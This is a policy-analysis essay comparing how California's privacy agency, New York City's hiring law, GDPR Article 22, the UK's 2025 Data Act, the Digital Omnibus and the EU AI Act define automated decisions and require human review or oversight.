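For hiring, admissions, allocating work and setting pay, a business doesn't have to offer an opt-out or an appeal if its software works for the business's purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The November proposal would also have required the business to show that it needed the software for that purpose, evaluate it for accuracy and discrimination, and adopt policies and training to keep it accurate and nondiscriminatory. Under the final rules, an employer that meets the remaining conditions can let software alone reject a job applicant. The applicant is still entitled to a notice and an explanation, but has no right to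 opt out or to reach a human. The exception doesn't cover dismissals, so an employer that automates them must offer either the opt-out or the appeal.

The marks below compare the November 2024 proposal with the rules that the agency adopted.

| Part of the mandate | Change |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Narrowed: from "a key factor" to "without human involvement" |
| Decisions covered | Narrowed: no insurance, criminal justice or essential goods |
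| Who reviews | Strengthened: the rules spell out the reviewer's knowledge |
| What the reviewer does | Strengthened: must analyse the output and other relevant information |
| Timing | Kept: the appeal follows the decision |
| Exceptions | Narrowed: employers can more easily avoid the opt-out in hiring, work allocation and pay |
| Enforcement | Narrowed: no notice to people after an adverse decision |
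| Start date | Narrowed: businesses have until 1 January 2027 |

Colorado's legislators also described the review more fully while reducing the number of cases that need one. In California, the fuller description itself reduces that number, because it also defines which businesses are exempt.

### Who asked for what, and when

The dispute over cost began before the formal proposal. *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Behnke, Chang and colleagues, 2024), prepared for the agency, estimated that the whole package, which also covered cybersecurity audits and privacy risk assessments, would cost businesses $3.5 billion in its first year. On 8 November 2024 the state Chamber of Commerce replied in *Proposed Privacy Regulations Will Hurt Business, Consumers* (CalChamber Alert, 2024) that the agency had understated the costs. The Chamber relied on a report by CMC (2024), which also said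 the opt-out rights went "well beyond the scope" of rules to implement the privacy law.

The agency published its proposal two weeks later and took comments until 19 February 2025. It received more than 1,600 pages of comments (Data Privacy and Security Insider, *Stall on Automated Decision-Making Technology Rules from the California Privacy Protection Agency*, 2025). In its comment of 18 February, CalChamber (2025) accused the agency of exceeding its authority and encroaching on efforts by the legislature and the governor to "strike a balance" on automated decision-making technology. Eighteen legislators said in a letter that month that the agency lacked authority over AI (Privacy Daily, *Calif. Privacy Board Weighs Automated Decision Rules Next Week*, 2025).

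The board met on 4 April. Wilson Sonsini's *CPPA Board Grapples with Public Concerns* (2025) describes three definitions that staff had drafted in response to comments. The first was broader than the proposal and covered software that assisted a human if it materially affected consumers. The second covered software that "substantially replaces" human decisions. The third and narrowest was limited to solely automated decisions made without human oversight. The board mainly discussed the first two.

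Alastair Mactaggart, a board member who had led the ballot campaigns for California's privacy law, was the main internal critic of the draft rules. He thought they strayed from privacy into regulating AI and warned that "we will be sued repeatedly and by many parties", according to IAPP's *CPPA trims requirements from proposed ADMT rules*. The chair, Jennifer Urban, answered that the discussion itself was "inviting litigation". The board then told staff to narrow the rules.

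After the board's April meeting, Governor Newsom wrote to the agency that he was "pleased to learn about the Board's decision", according to Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025). His letter came too late to have caused that decision, but board members may already have known his views, since the Chamber's February comment had appealed to those views.

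Staff returned with a new text on 1 May. It used the middle option's phrase "substantially replace" but defined it as deciding "without human involvement", the main feature of the narrowest option. The new text differs from the narrowest option because of its three-part test, under which a business cannot avoid the rules by giving a human a token role. Urban said staff had cut the ADMT rules "to the bone".

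At that meeting the agency's lawyer, Philip Laird, said that changes to lower businesses' costs reflected the policy preferences board members had expressed in April (California Privacy Protection Agency, *Reporter's Transcript of Proceedings*, 2025). He added that the agency had authority to adopt stronger protections even at a higher cost, and that the board could still go back to them. He also reminded members that they had until November to finish or would have to start the process again.

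The board voted 5 to 0 to seek comments on the new text. According to Privacy Daily's *Calif. Privacy Agency Provides 'More Time to Digest' Revised ADMT Draft* (2025), the advocacy group TechEquity feared that employers would avoid the rules by certifying that they were exempt, while a business lobbyist welcomed the definition.

The agency received hundreds of comments by the 2 June deadline. Some commenters asked for further cuts to the rules. One wanted them to apply only to fully automated systems, and others wanted reviewers to consider "necessary" rather than "relevant" information, arguing that a reviewer might never finish reading everything relevant. The agency replied that the statute was not limited to "solely" automated decisions and that reviewers did not have to read "all" information. It also refused to exempt the search software that recruiters use to filter candidates. Other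 commenters wanted broader rules, and the agency rejected their requests to restore the 2023 definition or to include all software that assists a decision.

The agency made one small change after this round, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025) reports that it made none. Commenters worried that the phrase "ADMT includes profiling" might cover profiling that led to no decision, and one suggested adding "that replaces or substantially replaces human decisionmaking". The agency disagreed that the text was unclear, then added nearly those words and classed the edit as non-substantial. A researcher who counted only the replies marked "agree" would miss this change.

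The board adopted the rules 5 to 0 on 24 July 2025. IAPP's *CPPA Board finalizes long-awaited ADMT, risk assessment rules* reported that Mactaggart voted for them and told colleagues that "nothing is written in stone".

### How much the cuts saved

The agency estimated that its revisions cut the ten-year cost of the whole package from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion. The ADMT rules account for $447.7 million of the remaining cost, or 9 per cent. The agency expects these rules to apply to 5,233 businesses, a tenth of those the privacy law covers, so the average cost is about $8,600 a year per business. It based the one-in-ten figure on its own "knowledge and expertise" about how businesses use the software, not on a survey.

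The final statement does not give the share of the saving that came from the ADMT changes. Privacy World reported that the changes cut businesses' ADMT costs by 83 per cent. If that percentage holds over ten years, the earlier ADMT rules would have cost about $2.6 billion, and narrowing them saved about $2.2 billion, a little under half the total saving. The true share could be quite different, because the 83 per cent may apply only to the first year.

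Much of the rest came from cybersecurity audits, which the agency shortened and phased in over several years. Part of it was an accounting correction, in which the agency stopped counting some security work as a cost of the new rules because it decided that all businesses should already be following a security framework under existing law.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's final package has a lower estimated cost than an option the agency had once considered too weak. The agency's 2024 assessment included this "less stringent" alternative and concluded that the stronger proposal struck "a good balance". The agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* puts the alternative at $7.8 billion over ten years, $3 billion more than the rules the board adopted. The two packages differ in content, so the lower cost does not mean that every final rule is weaker than its counterpart, but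 it shows how far the board moved on cost.

The ADMT rules were also an easy target because, in the agency's estimates, every cut to them saved money without reducing benefits. The agency expects the package to produce $282 billion in benefits over ten years, all from avoided cybercrime, which it credits to the audits and risk assessments. It gave no figure for benefits such as a fairer loan decision or a corrected dismissal, which it said could not be quantified.

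### New York City: who decides whether the law applies

Some of the agency's critics said that businesses had already used a little human involvement to avoid a similar law, New York City's Local Law 144. Under that law, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, employers that use certain hiring and promotion software must have an independent auditor test it each year for race and sex bias, and must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The law does not require human review, but it raises the same problem because it applies only if the software's output serves to "substantially assist or replace" an employer's own judgement.

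The city council left that phrase undefined, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection defined it by rule in 2023. Under the rule, the phrase applies only when the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a human's decision.

New York City's law applies if an employer gives a software score 40 per cent of the weight in a hiring decision, an interview 30 per cent and references 30 per cent. If the score and the interview get 35 per cent each, the law doesn't apply unless the score overrules the other evidence. Few managers write such weights down, so an employer can usually say that the interview mattered at least as much as the score. Unlike California's rule, the city's doesn't specify how well the human has to do her part.

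The department also weakened the closest thing the law had to an opt-out. The law requires the notice to let a candidate request "an alternative selection process or accommodation". Under the department's rules, an employer does not have to provide an alternative process when a candidate requests one.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, as a job applicant would, for the documents the law requires. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, under 5 per cent, and notices to candidates from 13.

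These figures don't measure how many employers broke the law, because an employer might have posted nothing if it used no such software, if it had decided that its managers' judgement counted for more than the score, or if it was ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider cannot tell which explanation applies. They also found that nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb for spotting discrimination in selection rates. Employers with worse results may have had a reason to conclude that the law did not apply to them.

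In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office published an audit of the city's enforcement of its hiring rules. The city department responsible for enforcement had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department had received only two complaints about hiring software in the two years to June 2025, and three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the right office.

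Some of the employers that the students found to be silent were probably breaking the law, though the auditors called their cases potential violations, not proven ones. The low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers complied, because candidates who receive no notice seldom know they have grounds to complain.

California's test is stricter, and its ADMT duties have not yet begun, so nobody knows yet whether businesses will use it the same way. But a business that decides it is outside the ADMT rules does not have to tell the agency or publish its reasons, and the same gap defeated the students in New York. A short public statement from each such business, naming the decisions and describing the reviewers' training, would at least give an auditor a starting point.

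### Which explanations the files support

Pressure from organised interests is the best-supported explanation for the large narrowing in California. The Chamber objected to the scope of the rules before the board cut it, and the board removed duties that would have cost businesses a great deal. The agency also wrote that it changed the definition "in response to public comments that recommended narrowing" it. That statement is stronger evidence than a match between a request and a result, because the agency itself gave the request as a reason.

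This evidence is not conclusive, because agencies also cite comments to protect their rules in court. The published replies identify comments by number and merge similar ones, so they don't show whose argument persuaded the board. Businesses also won almost nothing in the second round, when the board had what it wanted and little time left. The board member who criticized the broad draft most persistently was a privacy campaigner, and his worry about lawsuits and legal authority may have influenced the board as much as companies' concerns about costs.

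Correcting mistakes in the first draft explains the changes of early 2024 better than those of 2025. By 2025, the agency had already exempted calculators and spreadsheets. It denied that its earlier text on AI had been confusing, impractical or too broad, and said it was simplifying the rules for businesses "at this time". Insurance decisions are also too serious to count as harmless uses that the first draft covered by accident.

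Bargaining played some part. Five members with different views had to agree before November, and both votes were unanimous. The agency said it might return to the definition later, which made it easier for supporters of a broad rule to accept a narrow one. But bargaining would be expected to produce a vaguer term, and the board chose a more precise one. The deadline explains why members settled quickly, but not why they sided with businesses.

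Doubt about human review does not explain why the agency narrowed the rules. The agency narrowed them because it considered decisions made without a human riskier, which assumes that a human makes a decision safer. The commenters who cited research on automation bias wanted the rules to cover more decisions, and the agency rejected that request.

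## How EU and UK data protection law came to cover only "solely" automated decisions

In 2025, California's privacy agency narrowed its rules to decisions made "without human involvement", which is close to the condition European law has used for almost fifty years. The phrase "sole basis" was already in the first draft of the French law from which the EU rules descend. The European Parliament has since adopted a much broader text once, in 2014, but it lost that wording in the negotiations that followed.

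### France's two triggers

In the 1970s a news report revealed SAFARI, a French government plan to link all the data it held on each citizen through a single identifier. The scandal led to a data protection law. *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020) reprints the law's successive versions. The government's draft of August 1976 barred courts and public bodies from making decisions that judged a person's behaviour if automated processing was the "seul fondement", or sole basis, for them.

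French legislators strengthened the mandate in two ways before the law passed in 1978. They extended the rule to private decisions, and they deleted "seul" ("sole") from the rule for courts, so a judge could not base a decision even partly on a computer profile. They also narrowed the mandate by limiting both rules to processing that defined someone's profile or personality.

The parliamentary report on the bill mentioned "crime coefficients" in the United States and warned of a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer". It conceded that human decisions could also be wrong. An official who copies a computer's score onto a form is also escaping responsibility, but only the rule for courts clearly covered this. The rule about the "sole basis" of a decision did not.

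Some countries outside the EU still use the wider wording, so European drafters had another model available. Morocco and Senegal adopted France's stricter rule for courts, and Uruguay's law gives people a right against significant decisions based on automated processing, without using the word "solely".

### The 1995 Directive

In 1990, the European Commission proposed an EU-wide right as part of what became the Data Protection Directive. People would have the right not to be subject to "an administrative or private decision" that assessed their conduct with automated processing "as its sole basis". The proposal left out the French rule on court decisions, which was the only French rule that covered partly automated decisions.

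Over the next five years, the EU institutions kept the trigger and added exceptions. In 1992 the European Parliament asked for exceptions, including one where the person had consented, and for a right to challenge "the information and arguments used" against them. In its amended proposal later that year, the Commission rejected the consent exception but allowed automated decisions for contracts and where a law authorised them. A company that turned down a person's request for a contract had to have safeguards, which "must include" a way for that person to defend his point of view.

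By 1995 the Council had changed "must include" to "such as", which turned a required safeguard into an example of one. Article 15 of the final Directive kept that wording. A company that granted the person's request did not have to provide any safeguard.

In 1992, the Commission explained its worry that software's results look "objective and incontrovertible", so that a human decision-maker "may attach too much weight" to them. This problem, called automation bias, affects people who decide with the help of software, but the trigger the Commission proposed was aimed mainly at decisions in which no human takes part.

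The rule entered the Directive at France's insistence, according to Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022) in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*, and Djeffal reports that governments disagreed about having such a rule at all. This may explain why nobody pressed for a broader rule, since supporters were already struggling to keep a narrow one.

### Four texts for the GDPR

In 2012, the Commission proposed replacing the Directive. The table compares the main wording in its proposal, the Parliament's 2014 text, the Council's 2015 position and the final Article 22 of the GDPR.

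| Text | What the rule covers | How automated it must be | Effect on the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2012 | A "measure" | "Solely" | Legal, or "significantly affects" |
| Parliament, 2014 | Profiling that leads to a measure | "Solely or predominantly" | Legal, or "similarly significantly" affects |
| Council, 2015 | A "decision" | "Solely" | Legal, or "significantly affects" |
| Final GDPR, 2016 | A "decision" | "Solely" | Legal, or "similarly significantly affects" |

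The Parliament's version would have changed the most. It would have required profiling with these effects to "include human assessment" and an explanation of the decision reached after that assessment. At the invented employer, its wording "solely or predominantly" would have covered both the 50 dismissals that software decided alone and the 400 in which a manager acted mainly on a score, and a person would have had to assess each one.

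The Parliament's text had flaws. It required human assessment in every case, so the right it also gave people to obtain that assessment would have added little. A recital (an explanatory passage without binding force of its own) also presumed that profiling did not significantly affect anyone if the data were pseudonymised, meaning stripped of direct identifiers such as names. A company could have tried to escape the rule by replacing names with codes.

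In 2013, members of the Parliament copied dozens of GDPR amendments from corporate papers. The copying evidently did not decide this clause, because a year later the Parliament adopted the strictest rule of the three institutions on when it applies.

The Council was more receptive to industry, but it did not give companies what they asked for either. IAPP reports that companies thought "significantly affects" was vague enough to cover many ordinary business practices, and proposed limiting the rule to "unfair and discriminatory" processing. The Irish Presidency, which chaired the Council's talks in early 2013, suggested a test of "severe negative effects", and the next two presidencies considered it. That test could have excluded a refused credit card, for example, on the ground that the applicant could try another bank. Too few governments supported it, and the Council returned to roughly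 the Commission's test.

### What the trilogue kept

Article 22 was one of the last issues negotiators settled. The Council's focus on decisions prevailed over the Parliament's focus on profiling. The Parliament's negotiators supplied the words "similarly significantly affects".

The GDPR also kept some of the Parliament's changes to the exceptions. The Commission had proposed to allow automated decisions taken "in the course of" entering into or performing a contract. The Parliament's text required them to be "necessary" for the contract, and so does the final one. The Commission had also proposed to give itself the power to specify safeguards. The Parliament wanted a board of data protection authorities to issue guidelines instead, and the GDPR gives that job to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB).

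But the final law left out the Parliament's word "predominantly" and its requirement for human assessment, and moved its demand for an explanation into a recital. IAPP, in its account of the talks, does not say why "predominantly" was dropped. Bargaining explains it reasonably well, since the Commission and the Council had both started from "solely" and the Parliament won several other points. Pressure from companies may also have helped, because they wanted a narrower rule. However, the request that IAPP documents was about how serious a decision's effect must be, and the companies did not get what they asked for.

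### The exceptions and the right to a human

Article 22 allows solely automated decisions in three situations: when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them, and when the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, an organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, that law must contain "suitable measures", but the GDPR does not explicitly require these to include human intervention. The GDPR further restricts decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

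Article 22 therefore has two separate roles for a human. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems*, describe the first as a human in the loop, whose involvement keeps the decision from being solely automated. The second intervenes only on request, once an exception has allowed a solely automated decision. A bank that relies on the contract exception can let software refuse 1,000 loan applications and have a person review only those whose applicants object. Lazcoz and de Hert repeat another scholar's comparison of the article to Swiss cheese, in which the exceptions are large holes.

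Scholars have also disputed whether Article 22 prohibits these decisions or only lets people object to them. Under a prohibition, an organisation outside the exceptions breaks the law even if nobody complains, whereas a right to object would let it automate every decision and arrange an alternative for anyone who asks. Thouvenin and colleagues favour the second reading, but they acknowledge that most scholars, the data protection authorities and three national courts have taken the first. The EU's Court of Justice has since also read Article 22 as a prohibition, in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment on credit scoring.

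### A second-class right?

Lazcoz and de Hert call Article 22 "an unenforceable second-class right". They argue that it has ended up like Article 15 of the Directive, which authorities rarely enforced, few people understood and companies easily avoided. Article 22 is hard to enforce partly because people have no right to learn whether, or how, a human took part in a decision about them. A rejected applicant may see only a letter with a manager's name on it. The same gap makes California's privacy rules and New York City's hiring law hard to enforce.

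Two court cases show how Article 22's application depends on whether a decision is solely automated. In 2020 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that software assessing jobseekers' prospects only supported decisions by staff, so those decisions were not fully automated. In 2021 an Amsterdam court considered the taxi app Ola, which automatically determined whether rides were valid and imposed deductions or fines on drivers. No human was involved in imposing these penalties, and the court applied Article 22.

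That ruling shows that the rule can be enforced. Italy's data protection authority also fined the food delivery platform Foodinho €2.6 million in 2021. It found, among other violations, that the company lacked the safeguards that Article 22 requires when a contract justifies automated decisions. But there have been few such cases for a rule that applies to lending, hiring and gig work across the EU.

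Regulators have also tried to stop companies from avoiding Article 22 by adding a token human reviewer. In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that the article still applies unless the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the result, and some actual influence on it. If a manager confirms every score without looking at anything else, the decision still counts as solely automated.

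Lazcoz and de Hert report that courts have accepted this standard, although it remains hard to define. They want organisations to show in advance, through the impact assessments the GDPR already requires for risky processing, that their reviewers can do the job. This would put less of the burden on the people affected.

The guidelines restore only part of the protection lost when the Parliament's word "predominantly" was left out of the law. A manager who reads each file carefully but gives the score most of the weight still has real influence over the decisions, so they fall outside Article 22, although the Parliament's wording would have covered them.

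### The United Kingdom: from prohibition to permission

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU. Its government then introduced three data bills, and the third became the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

The Act replaces Article 22 with a rule that allows organisations to take significant decisions by software alone if they tell people about them and let people make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Organisations no longer need to show that a contract requires the decision, that a law authorises it or that the person consented. An employer can now let software reject job applicants without meeting any of these three conditions, provided that a human is available to those who challenge the result. The older, stricter approach still applies to decisions that use sensitive data.

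The Act makes one change that could help the people affected, by defining a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. An employer therefore can't avoid the rules by having someone click "confirm". In the EU, this test appears only in regulators' guidance. However, the Act also lets the secretary of state make regulations on what counts as meaningful, and so influence which decisions the rules cover.

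A member of the House of Lords who tried to amend the bill warned in Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision-making in the Data (Use and Access) Bill* that ministers could use the power to waive restrictions wherever a human could not practicably influence the software or would make it perform worse. A minister could equally use the power to set a demanding definition, but whether that happens depends on who holds the office.

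He proposed two amendments, both of which failed. One would have given everyone subject to an automated decision a free, personalised explanation, in plain language, of which of their data had probably influenced the result or what change in the data would have led to a better one. The other would have required human reviewers to have adequate capabilities, training and authority to correct decisions.

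The minister replied that the bill already aimed at meaningful human involvement, and that the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's privacy regulator, would update its guidance on human review. Her reply fits the delegation explanation for the second amendment, since the government accepted the aim and left the detail to others. It is a less convincing reason to reject a short list of qualifications, because "training" and "authority", which the EU's AI Act already lists, will not go out of date as technology changes.

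The government's main change in the Act was to lift the prohibition from every significant decision that does not use sensitive data, including decisions on jobs and loans. This change is too large to count as the correction of a drafting error. A correction could have exempted low-risk decisions or widened the contract exception.

### The Digital Omnibus: a rewrite that governments resisted

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed two changes of its own to Article 22, which it presented as clarifications. They are part of a Digital Omnibus separate from the one that has already amended the AI Act.

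First, the Commission wanted the rule to state that solely automated decisions "are allowed when specific conditions are met", instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The conditions would have stayed much the same, but in a doubtful case a court could more easily interpret a rule framed as a permission in the company's favour.

The second concerned the word "necessary" in the contract exception, which the Parliament had sought in 2014. Suppose a lender could employ staff to read its loan applications but prefers to let software decide. At present, a regulator could argue that automation is not necessary for the loan because people could do the work. Under the Commission's proposal, that possibility would not prevent the lender from automating the decision. A refused applicant could still ask for a human, who would review the decision instead of making it.

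Governments started to retreat from the proposal within three months. On 20 February they received the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). The digital rights network EDRi welcomed the draft, and its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the changes to the structure of Article 22 appeared to be gone. In April the Council's explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirmed that the new text preserved "the prohibition with limited exemptions".

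But the governments kept the Commission's second change. Recital 38 of the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (May 2026) restores the language of a right but still allows a contract to justify an automated decision even if automation is not the only way to make it. EDRi's welcome was somewhat premature, because the lender in the example would still get most of what it wanted.

It is unclear how much the data protection authorities contributed to the retreat. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion on the Omnibus, and the Council's presidency considered it, according to the April note. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* credits the authorities, along with academics and civil society. But the presidency attributes its text on Article 22 to demands from "several delegations", meaning governments. White's *EU member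 states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* quotes an objection from the EDPS, but to a different change, which concerns the definition of personal data. The authorities may have persuaded the governments on Article 22 as well, but these documents do not establish it.

Supporters of the reform were disappointed. Sweden's main business federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Omnibus had taken a step in entirely the wrong direction. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) objected that what remained of several GDPR reforms had largely moved into recitals and EDPB guidance, which are not binding. Vague duties usually benefit businesses, but here the vagueness may limit a concession made to them. A lender that relies on recital 38 could still lose in court if judges give the word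 "necessary" its ordinary meaning.

The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. White's summary does not mention Article 22, which suggests they did not reverse course after May. The trilogue cannot begin until the Parliament also has a position. Its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. On 7 December, Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus* reported that the Parliament had paused its talks because its largest group, the centre-right European People's Party, was split. Article 22 therefore still applies as negotiators wrote it in 2016.

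### The scorecard

The first two columns compare the Commission's original proposal with the final law. The last two compare the GDPR's Article 22 with the UK Act and with the Council's May 2026 text, which is not yet law.

| Part of the mandate | Directive (1990 to 1995) | GDPR (2012 to 2016) | UK Act (2025) | Omnibus (Council text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Kept: "sole basis" became "solely" | Kept: "solely" | Strengthened: token involvement does not count. Left vague: a minister may define "meaningful" | Kept: "solely" |
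| Decisions covered | Narrowed: only those with legal or significant effects | Strengthened: no longer only evaluations of personal traits, though some scholars disagree | Kept | Kept |
| Who reviews | Kept: no qualifications | Kept: no qualifications | Kept: no qualifications | Kept: no qualifications |
| What the human does | Kept: no duty to review | Strengthened: must intervene on request under two exceptions | Kept: intervenes on request | Kept: intervenes on request |
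| Exceptions | Narrowed: contracts and legal authorisation added | Strengthened: must be "necessary" for a contract | Narrowed: permitted generally, except with sensitive data | Narrowed: "necessary" becomes easier to satisfy |

The GDPR column depends heavily on which text it starts from. If it started from the Parliament's 2014 text instead of the Commission's proposal, the trigger would be listed as "narrowed" and the compulsory human assessment as "removed".

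## The EU AI Act and the Platform Work Directive: two negotiations compared

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only when software decides alone. Two newer EU laws require human oversight even when people take part in the decision. The AI Act covers high-risk systems in many sectors, from hiring to border control. The Platform Work Directive covers companies that organise work through an app, such as ride-hailing and food delivery platforms. The Commission proposed both in 2021, and the Parliament and the Council adopted them in 2024. Negotiators weakened some of the AI Act's human oversight requirements and strengthened others. They strengthened the directive's oversight requirements but made a separate rule on who counts as an employee much vaguer.

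### From "fully" to "properly" understand

Article 14 of the AI Act puts its duties on providers, the Act's term for developers. They must supply a system so that its overseers can understand it, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) sets out the three institutions' drafts side by side, and the European Commission publishes the text in force.

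| Text | How well overseers must be able to understand the system | Limit on the provider's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | "fully understand" its capacities and limitations | "as appropriate to the circumstances" |
| Council, 2022 | "understand" them | "as appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances" |
| Parliament, 2023 | "sufficiently understand" the "relevant" ones | "as appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances" |
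| Final law, 2024 | "properly understand" the "relevant" ones | "as appropriate and proportionate" |

Both the Parliament and the Council dropped "fully". France, which chaired the Council's talks in early 2022, wrote in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2022) that it changed this paragraph to make clear that the technical requirements fall on the provider, and to ensure that they were "not too excessive". Correction is a good explanation for dropping the word. Even the developers of a large machine-learning model don't fully understand it, so reading "fully" literally could have kept many systems off the market.

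The same sentence also had a smaller cut. The Commission wanted overseers to be able to detect and address signs of malfunction "as soon as possible". The Council deleted the whole clause and the Parliament kept it. The final law includes detecting and addressing anomalies but omits "as soon as possible". Correcting an impossible standard doesn't explain this omission, because overseers can act quickly.

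The law also requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". This idea came from the Parliament's draft, which called for oversight "proportionate to the risks". The final wording could justify a lighter measure for a simple system, but it also gives a regulator grounds to demand more for a system that acts with little human input. The word "proportionate" in the table is more useful to providers, who can argue that a measure costs too much for what it achieves. The phrase "when technically feasible" in Article 14 was already in the Commission's proposal, so it did not weaken the proposal.

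Negotiators strengthened the AI Act's requirement for a stop button. The Commission's proposal required a way to interrupt the system. The Parliament added that the system must halt in a safe state, but it also proposed an exception for cases where human interference would increase the risks or "negatively impact the performance". Almost any interruption reduces performance, so a provider could have used the exception to avoid the duty. The final law includes the safe halt requirement but not the exception.

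### Two people to confirm a match

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, the Commission proposed that nobody should act on a match until at least two people had verified it. In January 2022 the Council added that they must verify it separately, to make the check more effective. The Parliament added that both people need competence, training and authority. But by December 2022 the Council had also added an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. All three changes survived into the final law.

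An invented example shows why "separately" is important. Suppose a system produces 1,000 false matches, and each reviewer wrongly confirms one in ten. A single reviewer would let 100 through. Two reviewers whose errors were independent would let through 10, but if the second followed the first, they would still let through 100. Real reviewers would probably fall somewhere in between, because the same blurred image can mislead both.

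The exception takes effect only if EU or national law treats the two-person check as disproportionate, and the rest of Article 14 still applies. But a government that wants to spare its police the extra work can write such a law itself.

### A new duty for deployers

The largest gain concerns the organisations that use high-risk systems. The Commission's proposal required them to follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system, but did not specify who should monitor it. An employer could have chosen a trainee with no power to overrule the software, unless the instructions prohibited this.

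The Council added a duty to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". The Parliament wanted them to have the necessary resources as well. The final Article 26 uses the Council's words and adds "the necessary support". The Council weakened the two-person check, but it also made the most important improvement in the mandate.

The duty does not require anyone to review individual decisions. At the invented employer, software played a part in 750 of the 1,000 dismissals. One trained person with authority to intervene could monitor the system used in all 750 without reading any worker's file.

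### The filter

The Commission's proposal classified every system on the Act's list of sensitive uses as high-risk. The Council and the Parliament each added a filter that removes some of these systems from the high-risk category, and so exempts them from the human oversight requirement.

The Council's filter would have exempted a system whose output was "purely accessory" to the decision, and left the Commission to specify when that was the case. The Parliament's would have exempted systems that posed no significant risk of harm, but a provider claiming the exemption would have had to notify the national authority, which would have had three months to object. A provider that misclassified a system and sold it before that deadline could have been fined.

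In the final version, the European Commission's *Article 6* exempts systems that pose no significant risk, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". Colorado's legislators later used nearly the same words to define what triggers their law. A tool that puts CVs into a standard format could qualify for the EU exemption. But the Act always treats profiling for a listed use as high-risk, so the oversight requirement still applies to most software that scores workers or borrowers.

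Providers now decide for themselves whether they qualify. According to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act High-Risk Systems*, they must document their assessment before selling the system and register it in an EU database, and they risk penalties if they get it wrong. This arrangement is weaker than the Parliament's three-month check but stronger than New York City's hiring rules, under which an employer can decide that it is exempt without telling anyone.

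Freshfields reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines of 2026, having a human in the process is not enough to exempt a system from the high-risk class, but it may support a provider's argument that the system does only limited or preparatory work. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that a system meant only to support a human decision may still determine it if the human relies on it too much. They suggest requiring providers to address automation bias in their self-assessment before claiming the exemption.

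Business liked the filter. BusinessEurope (2022), the employers' federation, commended the Council's decisions on high-risk classification, although it remained "gravely troubled" by the Act as a whole. Its praise doesn't show that business asked for the filter. According to Digital Watch's *EU’s AI Act*, the Parliament's own legal office criticised the exemptions, but the leading members kept the filter anyway. The filter partly corrected the original list, which did cover trivial tools, but negotiators could have made that correction without dropping the Parliament's notification procedure.

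### Who decides what "properly" means

The Act leaves the detail of Article 14 to technical specifications called harmonised standards. In May 2023 the Commission asked two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. Their members are national standards organisations, whose committees rely heavily on experts from companies. Standards are not compulsory, but the law presumes that a provider who follows one complies with the requirements it covers. Most providers will therefore have good reason to treat the standard's account of "properly understand" as the rule.

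This delegates the definition, with the same advantages and risks as leaving it to an agency, although fewer outsiders watch a standards committee. Laux and Ruschemeier acknowledge that industry interests may capture the process. They also doubt that standards can settle every difficult question of values, such as how much unequal treatment is acceptable.

As of 2025, CEN and CENELEC had not yet published the standards. A year later, the EU was still waiting for standards and guidelines, and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives this as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. National authorities have started to issue their own guidance. Spain's AI agency, for example, has published a *Human oversight guideline* on Article 14.

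### Is awareness of automation bias enough?

Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers "to remain aware" of their tendency to rely too much on a system's output, known as automation bias. The Commission's first draft used the same words, so negotiators did not weaken them. But they dropped the Parliament's proposal that providers ensure overseers "are specifically made aware" of both automation bias and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

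Laux and Ruschemeier argue that requiring awareness of automation bias is not enough, and that the Act places this duty on the wrong party, the provider. Workload, tiredness, training and responsibility for the outcome affect automation bias, and the deployer controls most of these. A provider can display a warning, but it can't stop a hospital or bank from giving each reviewer 300 cases a day. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a simple, one-time notice.

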